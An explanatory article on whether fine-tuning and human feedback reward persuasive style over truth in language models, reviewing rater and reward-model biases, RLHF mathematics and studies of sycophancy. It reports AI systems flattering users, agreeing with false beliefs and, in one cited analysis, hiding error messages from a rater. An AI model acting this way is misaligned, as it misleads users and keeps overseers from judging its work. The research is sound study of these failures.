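# Whether fine-tuning and human feedback train language models for rhetoric rather than truth, and what this does to questions with several defensible answers

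## The claim and the training methods it concerns

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to follow the words so far. Developers turn the model into an assistant like ChatGPT by training it further on example answers and on people's judgements about which answers are better. People may prefer an answer because it is right, but also because it is fluent, confident, long or agreeable, and a model trained on their preferences can pick up any of these features.

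Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) made this risk a general criticism of the method in *To protect science we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators*. A year later the same researchers, all at the Oxford Internet Institute, sharpened the criticism in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024), arguing that fine-tuning and human feedback "optimize rhetoric over truth" and favour simple prompts and easily verified facts at the expense of complex questions with more than one correct answer. Rhetoric here means whatever makes an answer convincing, whether or not it is true.

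The charge has two parts, and one could be true without the other. Training might favour persuasion over truth even on plain matters of fact, or it might work well on matters of fact but never cover questions that have no single answer. The question "In what year did the First World War begin?" has an answer key, which is a reference answer (here, 1914) that settles whether a response is correct. "What caused the First World War?" is a multi-answer question, because informed people can defend more than one answer. Historians have blamed German policy, the alliance system, mobilisation plans and nationalism in the Balkans, in various mixtures. Some answers are still wrong, such as one that moves the assassination of Franz Ferdinand from Sarajevo to Vienna, and a response that presents one school's view as settled can mislead even if each sentence in it is true.

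### From predicted text to preferred answers

Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) at every point. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3, a model with further training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

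Internet text includes errors, jokes and fiction, and the model learns to predict all of it. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) argued that a model that faithfully represents such text can be expected to give some likelihood to false statements. *TruthfulQA* (2021), which introduced questions to test whether models repeat human falsehoods, added that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself. This hardly matters when a model is completing a sentence about the year the First World War began, because the correct continuation, 1914, is also the common one. But "The First World War was caused by" has many common continuations, and the most frequent may not be the best supported.

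Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model trains on example answers with the same next-token objective as before, except that only the answer's tokens count. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern for this method. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3, a base model, on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired contractors. A model trained this way can learn manner as well as content, so if the example answer about the war is confident and one-sided, the model can learn to answer that way too.

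People find it easier to compare answers than to write good ones, so developers also collect preference data, records of which of two or more answers a person judged better. Raters are paid to make these judgments, while users may give feedback as they use a product. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. For each prompt, a rater ranked four to nine answers; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The raters' instructions covered truthfulness, but when the criteria conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training and gave priority to truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. Lambert adds that the answer a rater chooses is often incorrect and only better than the alternatives shown.

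Raters cannot judge every answer that a model produces in training, so developers train another model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score s. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A a 50 per cent chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 raises this to about 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 to about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made.

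A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so a high score on its own carries no information about whether an answer is true. It predicts that raters would prefer the answer to others of the kind they saw. Truth affects the score to the extent that raters noticed it and cared about it. The prediction is also rough. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models matched the choices of raters outside their training group 69.6 per cent of the time, while the raters who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time.

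The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback proper, or RLHF. (People often use the name for the whole sequence.) The model writes answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores each complete answer, and an algorithm shifts the model's probabilities towards answers that score well. No person judges anything at this stage. Since the reward model only approximates human approval, developers subtract a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with:

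reward = s(answer) − β × log(p_new(answer) / p_old(answer))

Here p_new is the probability the model in training assigns to the answer, p_old is the probability the supervised fine-tuned model assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one.

Developers have added much to this recipe since 2023, and Lambert now treats RLHF as one part of a longer process. Where software can check the result, as in mathematics and code, developers compute the score from an answer key instead of a person's judgement. Lambert and his colleagues named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in 2024. Developers also use models in place of human raters, and some train several specialist models and then train a final model to reproduce their skills. They still use preferences as well. The published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model known for step-by-step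 reasoning, ends with a round that combines checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. An answer key could give 1914 as the year the First World War began, but the score for an answer about the war's causes still has to come from somebody's judgement or from a model that stands in for it.

### Four claims in one passage

Mittelstadt and colleagues wrote for scientists, before most of those additions. They start from next-word prediction, which makes a model more likely to produce a statement the more often it appears in the training text. In their view, this replaces truth with a kind of consensus, and they argue that human feedback does not fix it. Their argument takes three short paragraphs and has two references, neither of them to a test of human feedback. Those paragraphs and the 2024 restatement contain four claims that need different kinds of evidence.

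One claim is about raters, whom the authors call experts in rhetoric because they pick the most human-sounding or useful answer, being unable to assess truth beyond their own knowledge. A rater who remembers that the First World War began in 1914 will mark down an answer that gives 1916. But if she has to choose between two well-written paragraphs on the causes of the war, she has little except the writing to judge by unless she looks things up. The authors add that hiring experts helps less than one might hope, because expertise is partly subjective and the correct answer often depends on context. In 2023 they offered no evidence for this picture of raters. In 2024 they cited two experimental papers by other researchers, one by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo on raters' taste for assertive answers and one by Sharma and colleagues on sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user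 at the expense of accuracy. They concede in a footnote that the strength and generality of these findings need more research.

The paper also claims that RLHF will penalise obvious untruths but that nothing requires the resulting model to answer complex queries truthfully. It argues this from the design of the method and does not test it. It describes the design correctly, since no term in the Bradley-Terry formula or the reward refers to truth. But this does not show that the trained models are less truthful, and the early measurements suggest that the training helped. In tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, such as summaries, Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 made something up in 41 per cent of cases and InstructGPT in 21 per cent. On the *TruthfulQA* questions they report significant gains, which they call small, and a slight loss for one version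 of the smallest model.

These figures compare a finished model with GPT-3, so they mix the effect of the ratings with the effect of the example answers. A checker can also settle most such cases from the supplied text or a reference answer, so the figures are much more relevant to the year the war began than to its causes. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the view that human feedback simply sacrifices truth. Wachter and colleagues do not quite hold that view. They list raters' preference for factual answers among the ways developers can improve truthfulness, but object that the mechanism is not robust.

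The claim about multi-answer questions has the thinnest support. It is stated explicitly only in the 2024 article, which cites one source for it, a 2023 article by the same authors. The 2023 article discusses complex queries and context-dependent answers, but not questions with several correct answers, and neither article compares how models handle questions with one correct answer and questions with several. Elsewhere, the 2024 article gives an explanation that does not involve raters. It says that models do well when the correct answer is unambiguous and frequent in the training text, and worse when it is ambiguous, complex or time-sensitive. Better ratings would not remove a bias that comes from word frequency, at least not directly.

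Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent of the prompts that raters judged for InstructGPT's reward model, while classification and question answering made up about 18 per cent. These figures count against the simplest version of the claim, in which developers fill the training with facts because facts are easy to check. They do not refute the claim as a whole, because an open-ended prompt need not be a contested question. One of the paper's examples asks for a story about a bear at the beach. If feedback neglects contested questions such as the causes of a war, the more likely reason is that raters cannot tell a good account from one that is merely plausible.

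The remaining claim is that reliability on things that are easy to verify makes users more willing to accept errors elsewhere. Someone who has seen a chatbot get twenty dates right will probably not look hard at its paragraph on the alliance system. This is plausible, but the support for it is mostly argument. The 2023 passage gives no source. Elsewhere both articles cite Kidd and Birhane, who wrote in *Science* in 2023 about how AI can distort human beliefs, for the idea that users dwell on a model's successes and overlook its failures. The first article says this may happen and the second says it does. The psychological experiments that Wachter and colleagues cite tested the persuasive effect of fast and confident speech, not whether a good record on dates makes people trust a chatbot on causes.

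### Careless speech

Both articles treat blatant fabrication as a lesser danger than small inaccuracies and simplifications in a confident tone, which experts as well as lay readers can miss. In 2024 the authors named this careless speech and argued that the providers of language models should have a legal duty to minimise it. They took the term from the political scientist Hyvönen, who had used it for political talk that spreads confusion and stops debate, but they dropped the suggestion that anyone intends the damage.

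Wachter and colleagues define careless speech by form and by content. In form, it is text that a model generates in response to a factual prompt and that reaches the user as authoritative, objective or correct. The text need not claim authority openly; it is enough that an average user would reasonably take it as truthful. The category of factual prompts is wide. It includes a question about the best way to cook a steak, because even a matter of taste calls for some real cooking technique. In content, the text must have at least one of seven defects:

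- factual errors or inventions
- reliance on a single viewpoint or school of thought, above all where the debate is known to be plural
- incompleteness, where the statements are correct but context needed to interpret them is missing
- no sign of uncertainty, in words or numbers
- no references for factual claims
- references that do not come from the text they appear to cite
- inaccurate summaries of the sources cited

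An answer can be careless without containing a false sentence. Suppose a chatbot explains the outbreak of the war entirely through German ambitions, accurately and in an even, assured tone. It has relied on one school of historians, left out what the other schools would add and given no hint that historians disagree. A count of false statements would miss these faults, but the definition of careless speech covers them, so it can be applied to questions with several defensible answers. Careless speech is hard to count, however. The paper accepts that it is not an objective concept and that observers can reasonably disagree about whether a given answer qualifies.

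Their best-documented example is a simpler kind of error. On 1 October 2023 they asked ChatGPT 3.5 to summarise the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The answer said that processing personal data requires explicit consent, but consent is only one of several legal bases an organisation can rely on. When they instead gave the model a list of facts adapted from the UK data protection regulator's guidance and asked it to summarise the list, it got the point right. They recommend giving models vetted source text in this way.

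The error is a good example of what they fear, because the sentence sounds like the law and many readers would accept it. But it is weak evidence about training. It is one answer from one model, and we can't tell from it whether the mistake came from the ratings or from web pages that make the same mistake. It can also be checked against the regulation, so it doesn't address the harder half of the charge, which concerns questions with several defensible answers.

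Careless speech is close to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech meant to affect what listeners think by someone indifferent to whether it is true. Frankfurt considered this a greater enemy of truth than lying, which is deliberate falsehood. Wachter and colleagues reject the label for text from systems trained to sound convincing, for two reasons. Bullshit requires a speaker with intentions, which they decline to attribute to a language model. They also think the description fits, in theory, only a model without any fine-tuning, human feedback or other constraints. Developers train current models partly towards truth, alongside helpfulness, harmlessness and other aims, so truth has some influence on the output, but too little.

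That reply is in tension with the authors' main charge. They argue that fine-tuning and human feedback optimise rhetoric over truth, but a few pages later, when distinguishing careless speech from bullshit, they credit the same methods with bringing some regard for truth into the system. Both claims can be true if training encourages both accuracy and persuasiveness, and favours persuasiveness where raters cannot tell the two apart. The disagreement is then about how strongly training encourages each, and on which questions, which neither article measures.

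## What raters reward when they cannot check an answer

A rater can reward truth only where she recognises it, and the job leaves her little time to check. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo recruited raters through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for research. Each rater saw a prompt, which sometimes contained a whole news article, and two answers. She scored each answer from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), using whatever criteria she thought important. The instructions told her to imagine that she had sent the prompt herself and judge how happy she would be with the answer. They did not mention accuracy. Raters earned 30 pence per pair of answers, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so the typical rater spent less than 83 seconds on each pair, including the time to read the prompt.

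Raters who are paid for each pair of answers they compare earn less if they stop to check facts. A rater who looks up which country mobilised first in 1914 may finish one pair in the time another rater takes to finish three. Just by reading, she can judge whether an answer responds to the question, reads well, sounds knowledgeable and fits what she already believes. Raters who work for a developer may have better terms, but they face the same trade-off between speed and checking.

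### Which errors lower a score

Hosking and colleagues first tested which errors lower a text's overall score. They collected 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides), most of them written by four language models and the rest taken from the source datasets. One group of raters gave each text an overall score, and a separate group marked whether it contained each of ten kinds of error, including factual errors, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, and inconsistency with the request, such as a summary that changes a figure in the article. They then used a regression to estimate how much each error lowered the overall score. Six of the ten had an effect. Refusal lowered scores the most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered them much less.

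The low weights may mean that raters notice false statements but do not mind them much, or that they never notice them. The measure is also noisy. The raters who marked errors agreed least about factual ones (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.94 for refusals), and this kind of noise pulls an estimated effect towards zero.

Raters also had trouble separating accuracy from their general impression of an answer. To check that raters were paying attention, the researchers replaced one answer in some pairs with an answer to a different prompt. Raters passed this check, scoring the misplaced answer lower more than 97 per cent of the time. But they also rated it as less factual, although answering the wrong question does not make a statement less accurate. The researchers suspect that raters first form an opinion of the whole answer, which then influences how they judge its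 specific qualities.

### Confident answers hide errors

The main experiment varied tone. Five language models answered the same kinds of prompt under instructions that the raters never saw. Each instruction called for one of four styles: authoritative, assertive and persuasive; cautious and uncertain; technical; or simple, as if for a child. Raters then marked the errors in 1,500 outputs, this time with explicit instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. To estimate the true error rates, the three researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves. The table gives the percentage of outputs in which each group found an error.

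| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, raters | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, raters | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

The researchers found factual errors eleven times as often as the raters did in assertive answers, but less than twice as often in cautious ones. Raters reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, probably because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language had no comparable effect on the factual errors raters reported.

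The researchers' sample of 300 gives about 60 outputs for each style, so the difference between 20 and 25 per cent is about three outputs. The researchers also knew what they were testing for, and they concede that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased. But neither the sample size nor the possible bias comes close to explaining a gap between 2 and 25 per cent.

The effect of assertiveness on the overall score is harder to determine. Ratings of assertiveness and quality were closely correlated (0.68), but good answers may simply sound more assertive. The instruction to be cautious also made the content worse, so raters could have marked cautious answers down for their content rather than their tone. Refusals rose from 3.5 to 24 per cent, and one model, asked how to make sloe gin, replied that it did not know much about that and explained ordinary gin instead.

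### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether raters favour answers that agree with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of rated answers from Anthropic's published helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A regression on these comparisons predicted the rater's choice correctly 71.3 per cent of the time, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points, so the tendency to favour agreement was slight.

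GPT-4's judgment of what is truthful is a rough guide. A larger problem with the 2023 analysis is that it did not account for whether the user was right. Users often are, and a good answer should then agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the same Anthropic data, along with two other datasets, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were still somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the size of the effect varied between datasets, and the largest margins often appeared where agreement was appropriate. Some of the apparent reward for flattery in the 2023 analysis was therefore probably a reward for agreeing with users whose claims were valid.

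Sharma and colleagues also ran a direct test using 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they paired a reply that corrected the user and explained why with a reply that agreed persuasively. They generated 4,096 versions of the agreeable reply and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five raters judged each pair without internet access. None was the user who held the misconception, so flattery could not work on them directly. Even against these replies, raters tended to choose the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

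The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 gave more mixed results on the same material. It scored the agreeable reply above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, although the agreeable reply still scored higher 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Adding an explanation made the true answer do much better, so persuasiveness can also help the truth.

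Newer evidence suggests that language models used as judges can favour flattery more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen a single feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. To test for flattery, they used 100 prompts in which the user expresses an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. Three people compared the two versions of each answer, and the majority chose the more flattering one about half the time, as would be expected if people were indifferent to flattery. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, chose it roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

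Developers have since replaced all three models, and 100 prompts is a small sample. But the result matters for the second half of the Oxford charge, because a question about the worth of modern art has no answer key. If a developer replaces human ratings with a model's verdicts on such questions, the training data may contain more flattery than it would with human ratings.

### Length, lists and jargon

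Length is the easiest cue to measure. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports how often the longer of two answers won in three datasets. The longer answer won 55.7 per cent of the time in WebGPT, a set of human-rated long answers to open questions; 59.6 per cent on a technical forum where users' votes decided the winner; and 63.1 per cent in a dataset with artificial preferences.

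The raters' 56 to 44 preference for longer answers was mild, but the reward model trained on it developed a much stronger one. Among eight answers to the same WebGPT prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72. Singhal and colleagues traced this to training, during which the model never became confident either way on most comparisons. Where it did, it mostly favoured the longer answer, even when the rater had chosen the shorter one. When they balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation disappeared, but the model's accuracy on WebGPT fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. Most of what it had learned from those raters was therefore a preference for length. On the technical forum, the balanced model still reached 61.9 per cent, so it had learned something besides length from the votes there.

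Raters sometimes prefer longer answers because they contain more useful information. An account of the First World War that covers both German policy and the alliance system will be longer than one that covers only German policy, and may be better. Hosking and colleagues found that raters liked longer answers up to the point where they became repetitive. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites findings that reward models' scores rise with length when the extra words carry information, and that the rise flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. Part of the correlation between length and reward therefore reflects better answers, and a developer who removes all of it will also remove some of the reward for useful content.

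Some developers seem to have overcorrected for the preference for longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where a correct solution can be lengthened without becoming wrong. They padded correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477 and checked whether the models still scored them above incorrect solutions of ordinary length. The oldest model, from 2023, did no better than chance when both solutions had ordinary length, but favoured the correct one once it was padded. The developers of several newer models, including some of the best current ones, had curated their training data to remove this preference for length. These models had the opposite bias, and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

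Raters also tend to favour lists. In a sample of the data behind many open reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers contained a list, that answer had won 65.5 per cent of the time. In their rewriting experiment, models chose the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time. People liked the lists too, so the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15 per cent of cases. A list is fine for the benefits of exercise, but it suits the causes of a war less well because much of the historians' argument is about how the causes affected one another, which a list leaves out.

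Reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on both jargon and vagueness. The vague answers in this test made many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters punish such answers less because vague statements are harder to prove false. Across all five features they studied, answers with more of a feature tended to get slightly lower human approval (an average correlation of −0.12) and clearly higher scores from a reward model (+0.36). This counts against blaming raters alone. Much of the preference for superficial features arises when a model generalises from the ratings. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) aims to correct five stylistic biases, including length and the number of paragraphs.

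### Hedged and confident wording

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that raters disliked expressions of doubt but, contrary to the researchers' expectation, did not especially like expressions of certainty. They searched four public preference datasets for phrases such as "I'm 100% certain" and "I'm not sure, maybe", and compared winning and losing answers. Expressions of certainty were slightly more common in losing answers (2.95 per cent) than in winning ones (2.72 per cent), and so were expressions of doubt (5.02 against 4.47 per cent). In direct comparisons, hedged answers did worse than both plain and emphatic ones.

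However, plain statements also convey confidence. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an AI system's answers to trivia questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People chose to rely on answers with plain openings nearly 90 per cent of the time, about as often as on those with emphatic ones. Because raters mark down hedges but not plain statements, they favour answers that readers take as certain.

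The raters' dislike of hedging in the data is small and may be partly deserved, because hedging carries some information about accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues had nine models answer multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were right 32 per cent of the time and emphatic ones 53 per cent. The reward model trained on these datasets penalised hedging far more strongly than the raters had. It gave replies about capital cities an average score of 4.03 if they were plain, 0.82 if emphatic and −1.86 if hedged. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies would mean that the plain reply wins more than 99 per cent of comparisons.

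Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, controlled for answer quality by giving reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a random confidence score from 0 to 3 and the other with a random score from 7 to 10. The models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer. Preference datasets generally lack explicit confidence scores, so raters can hardly have taught the models this preference directly. The models must have carried it over from other signs of confidence.

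In 2026, Fein and colleagues tested five reward models by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers and leaving others direct. All five showed the same bias towards confidence, scoring wrong answers lower when they were hedged, whereas a sensible reward model would score them higher. When the correct answer carried the hedge, the models' accuracy in picking it out fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

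Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining by finding a direction in the reward model's internal activations that tracked hedging and subtracting it. Afterwards, the models scored direct answers higher on questions where they could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and hedged answers higher where they could not. Sycophancy was harder to correct this way, which the researchers attribute to its dependence on context.

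These experiments all concern doubt about questions with a right answer. A question with several defensible answers needs a different kind of qualification, such as "Historians disagree about how much blame Germany deserves", which reports a fact and which a writer can state with complete confidence. Zhou, Leng, Fein and their colleagues did not test whether reward models penalise sentences like that as they do "I'm not sure". If they do, the bias against hedging would push answers towards a single school of thought; otherwise, it would matter mainly on questions of fact.

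### Experts, time and sources

The test with misconceptions showed that people often prefer the true answer, so better working conditions might make them do so more reliably. None of these experiments varied expertise, time or access to sources separately. Sharma and colleagues did not let their raters use the internet because they wanted to see how well people judge in fields they do not know. They concluded that developers need methods beyond unaided, non-expert ratings.

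Access to sources does not seem to be enough for raters to catch factual errors. The raters who marked errors for Hosking and colleagues were told to use a search engine and earned 60 pence a pair, which at the same hourly rate allows just under three minutes. They reported factual errors in 4.3 per cent of ordinary answers, while the researchers found them in 20.3 per cent. The researchers were not experts on sloe gin or consumer products, but they annotated carefully and had a stake in the result. For claims that anyone can look up, time and motivation may matter more than expertise.

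The way the task is set up also affects the scores. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from two groups of raters, one that scored answers straight away and one that first went through the list of possible errors. The second group's scores followed the errors more closely in almost every category. Developers could copy this cheaply, though a checklist helps only with the errors a rater finds. The researchers also recommend using trained, well-motivated raters and carefully combining several people's judgements.

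The Oxford paper's objection that even expert raters cannot guarantee accuracy is weak for errors like its best example, ChatGPT's mistake about consent. A data protection lawyer would quickly catch that mistake, and catching most of the errors that Hosking's raters missed presumably required less knowledge.

Raters' own views are more likely to affect their choices when a question has several defensible answers. A historian of the First World War would catch an invented mobilisation date, but when choosing between two accurate accounts of the war's causes, she may well favour the one closer to her own school. Preference data record only which answer she chose, so they would not show whether she was rejecting an error or favouring her school.

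## How training amplifies a bias in the ratings

Raters' preferences for long, confident or agreeable answers are mostly mild, but RLHF can turn a slight preference into a strong habit because it optimizes for high scores instead of only copying the preferences. The strength of the habit depends on the size of the preference and on β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

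Averaging the reward over all the answers that the new model might give to a prompt yields the RLHF objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

average of s(answer) − β × KL(p_new, p_old)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(p_new / p_old) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the old one rarely gave. The objective has an exact solution:

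p_new(answer) = p_old(answer) × exp(s(answer) / β) / Z

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(s/β), then divides by Z, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. An answer the old model would never give stays at zero, so in this idealised form training only changes the probabilities of answers the model could already write.

β works like a price on change. When it is high, the multipliers are all close to 1 and the model hardly moves. As it falls, the same difference in score produces a larger difference in probability. Near zero, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the model gives only the highest-scoring answers among those the old model could produce. Real training algorithms approximate this solution. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same formula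 covers training with verifiable rewards.

### An illustration: polish against truth

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question, one plain and true, the other polished and false, and gives each 50 per cent of the time. Polish adds 1 to the reward. Truth adds 4q, where q is the chance that raters notice the error in the false answer. The true answer then scores 4q and the false one 1, so after training the odds are:

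p(true) / p(false) = exp((4q − 1) / β)

Most raters would notice a wrong year for the start of the First World War, so let q be 0.9 for that question. With β = 1, the true answer's share rises from 50 to about 93 per cent. Far fewer raters would notice a mistake in the order in which the powers mobilised. If q is 0.1 for that question, the true answer's share falls to about 35 per cent. The table gives this percentage for other values of β.

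| β | q = 0.9 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 50 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 99 | 50 | 23 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9 | 50 | 0.2 |

Truth and polish receive the same reward when q = 1/4. Training makes the true answer more likely when q is above 1/4 and less likely when q is below it, so the same procedure improves answers to the easy question and worsens answers to the hard one.

When β = 1 and the two answers start out equally likely, the solution matches the Bradley-Terry formula, so the model gives each answer as often as raters would choose it. On the hard question, raters choose the polished falsehood about 65 per cent of the time, and so does the model. Lower values of β exaggerate this preference. At β = 0.1, the model gives the falsehood more than 99 per cent of the time.

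Average accuracy can rise even as answers to hard questions get worse. On a test with eight easy questions for every two hard ones, for example, it would rise from 50 to about 82 per cent at β = 1. The early improvements that Ouyang and colleagues measured in InstructGPT are therefore compatible with worse answers to questions where raters miss the errors, but they are not evidence that this happened.

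### Where the illustration breaks down

The most important assumption is that polish earns the same bonus on both questions. If raters rely more on style when they cannot judge the content, the bonus will be larger on hard questions. A bonus of 2 instead of 1 would lower the true answer's share to about 17 per cent at q = 0.1 and β = 1. But if raters who cannot judge the content choose more or less at random, the bonus will be smaller, and at 0.4 or below, training would no longer lower the true answer's share on the hard question.

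The example also assumes that the false answer is more polished. If the true answer is more polished instead, it scores 1 + 4q against 0, and its share rises to about 80 per cent even at q = 0.1. If both answers are equally polished, its share rises to about 60 per cent at the same q. In both cases, training on these ratings helps on hard questions too, though less than on easy ones.

Reward models have done badly when style and truth conflict. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests them on right and wrong answers in several styles. A language model rewrites each detailed, formatted answer in two plainer versions, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), so a plain right answer can be paired with an elaborate wrong one. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, most of the reward models in the 2024 test did no better than chance, and *RM-Bench* highlights an accuracy of 46.6 per cent. The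 newer reward models that Fein and colleagues found to be biased against length would instead put a long true answer at a disadvantage.

In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), researchers supplemented the training data with comparisons in which the answer with a particular format always won. These comparisons made up less than 1 per cent of the data, but that was enough to bias the final model towards that format.

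Two other simplifications affect the size of the result. First, the example assumes the model starts out undecided. If it had started out giving the true answer 95 per cent of the time, training at q = 0.1 and β = 1 would have reduced that only to about 91 per cent. Second, the example assumes the reward for truth rises linearly with q, which is unlikely to hold exactly. If raters who notice the error prefer the true answer by 3 points and those who miss it prefer the polished one by 1, a reward model fitted to their combined choices would score the two answers equally at a q of about 0.34.

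More detailed models also have thresholds of this kind. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses raters who see only part of what an AI system did. In one example, the system installs software and can hide the error messages from the rater. RLHF selects either the better behaviour or the one that hides the errors, depending on whether a probability in the model is above a threshold.

For a question with several answers, q is meaningful only if one of the answers contains an error. Two accurate accounts of the war's causes would get the same reward for truth, so their total rewards would differ only because of polish. The model would come to give the more polished account about 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 88 per cent at β = 0.5, even though it was no better supported.

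### When training makes a model more sycophantic

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend this reasoning from two answers to any number. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. Let M be the average of the multiplier exp(s/β) within each group, weighted by how likely the starting model was to give each answer. Then, for any one prompt:

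change in agreement = p_agree × p_correct × (M_agree − M_correct) / Z

Here p_agree and p_correct are the two groups' shares before training. Agreement becomes more common exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct. The change is close to zero if the model already corrects the user nearly every time, so firm knowledge at the start protects against flattery later. (In the paper itself, β stands for the inverse of the quantity here, and a larger β means stronger optimisation.)

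When β is high, comparing the two groups' average scores is enough to predict which group training will favour. When β is low, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh all the others and reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99 in 100 corrections score 0 and the other scores 5. Agreement then averages 1 and correction only 0.05. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, training at β = 1 raises that share to 52 per cent, but training at β = 0.5 cuts it to 3 per cent, because the rare high-scoring corrections outweigh everything else. A rare and exceptionally persuasive falsehood could likewise make false answers more common, even if their average score is lower. A developer who checks only average scores may therefore predict the wrong outcome.

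Shapira and colleagues then trace the difference in scores to how raters choose between an answer that agrees and one that corrects. If the Bradley-Terry model fits their choices exactly, the gap in average scores equals the average log-odds that they prefer the agreeing answer. This average can be negative even if raters prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons. For example, if 19 in 20 agreeing answers beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, but the twentieth is so absurd that it wins only once in 10,000 comparisons, the average is slightly negative.

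The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. In one example, the user thinks that muscle can turn into fat without exercise. For each prompt, the researchers instructed language models to write 64 answers supporting the user and 64 correcting the error. Three open reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts.

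Shapira and colleagues also tested whether this gap predicts behaviour. They had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-n sampling). As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward model scored it higher and less common on the others. In a separate comparison, a model trained with reinforcement learning agreed with users' errors more often than the supervised fine-tuned model it started from.

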